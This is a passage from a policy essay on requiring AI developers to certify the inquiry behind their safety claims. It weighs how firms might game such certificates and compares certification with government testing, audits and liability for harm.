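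Readers would lose nothing if the duty stopped developers from making safety claims they hadn't tested. In a hypothetical case, one in five new models has a particular dangerous ability, and a test detects it nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. If developers wrote "no dangerous ability" only after a clean test, about 2% of those statements would be wrong. If half the developers wrote the same sentence without testing, about 12% would be wrong, and readers could not tell which ones to doubt. If the developers that hadn't tested said nothing, a regulator would at least know whom to question.

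### Certifying the easy part

A developer could meet the certificate requirement and still learn very little about its model, most simply by choosing tests that are easy to certify. A multiple-choice quiz gives a clear score that any officer can sign for. A trial in which volunteers plan laboratory work with the model's help costs far more, and its results may be ambiguous. A legal department might reasonably prefer the quiz, although the trial would reveal more about how dangerous the model is.

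The law could make the developer name the strongest practical test it decided not to run and explain that decision. Regulators could also specify the kind of test each subject needs. But if they were too precise, developers might train their models and plan their budgets around that test and neglect everything else.

Another danger is that developers will avoid looking for bad results. If a filing must include every known result that contradicts a claim, the easiest way to comply is to avoid finding any. Environmental regulators have the same problem when companies inspect their own plants. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2000) showed in an economic model that companies may avoid such inspections for fear that what they find will be used against them. They proposed making the fine depend on how hard the company had looked.

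A duty of reasonable inquiry does roughly that, because it punishes a developer for not looking and protects one that looked and was wrong. However, it applies only to subjects the developer makes claims about. A developer that says nothing about whether its model can manipulate people has no duty under the certificate to find out. This is another reason for the law to list the subjects a filing must cover.

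Lawyers might also rewrite the researchers' findings. Suppose a tester reports, "The model reached the final step twice, and I think a better set-up would succeed." The lawyers might change this in the filing to "No run completed the task." Both sentences are true, but only the tester's would alert a regulator.

Legal review can improve a filing too. A lawyer in Spokane told Hess that the hardest part of Rule 11 was explaining to clients that "you need independent proof of their claims". An AI company's lawyer could press an overconfident product manager for proof in the same way. The duty should keep that pressure without losing the tester's doubts, perhaps by attaching the head of evaluation's own unedited summary to the regulator's copy.

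Testers who know that a regulator may read their summary will write it more carefully and may save their frankest remarks for conversation. No rule can make them write down everything they think, but regulators could interview testers as well as read their records.

### Testing, audits and liability

Certification competes for money and political attention with three other ways of controlling the same risks.

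| Approach | When it works | What it catches best | Likely effect on candour | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of inquiry | Whenever somebody checks the record | Claims with no serious testing behind them | More facts, fewer bold conclusions | Careful work with poor tests |
| Government testing | Before release | Dangerous abilities that testers can draw out in the time they have | Little, unless developers must also share their own results | How the company monitors and contains its models |
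| Mandatory audits | Usually once a year | Broken promises and missing records | Good, if the auditor sees unredacted documents | Problems between audits or outside their scope |
| Liability for harm | After an accident | Dangerous conduct, whatever the company had claimed | May discourage staff from writing down doubts | Harm that nobody can trace or that the company can't pay for |

The great advantage of government testing is that it does not depend on the developer's word. Rule 11's history supports checking claims directly where possible. In the 1991 survey, 51% of judges called prompt rulings on motions to dismiss "very effective" against groundless litigation, compared with 23% for Rule 11 sanctions.

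A judge can often see from the court papers that a case is hopeless, while a government tester may need weeks to find out what a model can do. Testers who visit for a month will also know less than the people who built the model, and they can't tell from the model alone whether the company reads its security alerts. They would do best to focus on a few severe risks and use the developer's certified record to decide where to start. If their results contradicted a certified claim, the regulator would have a good reason to examine the inquiry the developer made before certifying it.

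An audit overlaps more with certification, because both depend on records. Auditors can judge a whole testing programme, including work that never led to a public claim. Each filing has its own certificate, so certification can cover a model that a company releases a week after the auditors leave. Certification also costs the developer less, at least until somebody challenges a certificate, but it works best when somebody also inspects the records.

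Liability for harm differs the most. The economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared it with safety regulation on four questions: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability because it lets them choose the best precautions. Liability also costs little until something goes wrong.

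The other two answers favour regulation, at least for catastrophes. A company that can pay no more than $100 billion would pay the same for a $1 trillion disaster as for a $100 billion one. Victims might also be unable to prove that a particular model had helped an attacker. Certification, like liability, uses the developer's knowledge, but it allows a penalty before anyone is hurt. Unlike liability, it gives a developer no direct reason to make a model safer, because a company could honestly certify that its model was dangerous and release it anyway.

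Combining the two would create a conflict over records. Certification encourages staff to write down their doubts, but after an accident a victim's lawyer could present those notes as proof that the company knew of the danger. American evidence law has dealt with a similar problem. If a company repairs a staircase after somebody falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because otherwise companies might leave staircases broken. Legislators could similarly protect doubts that a developer disclosed in its filing, while letting victims use any it left out.
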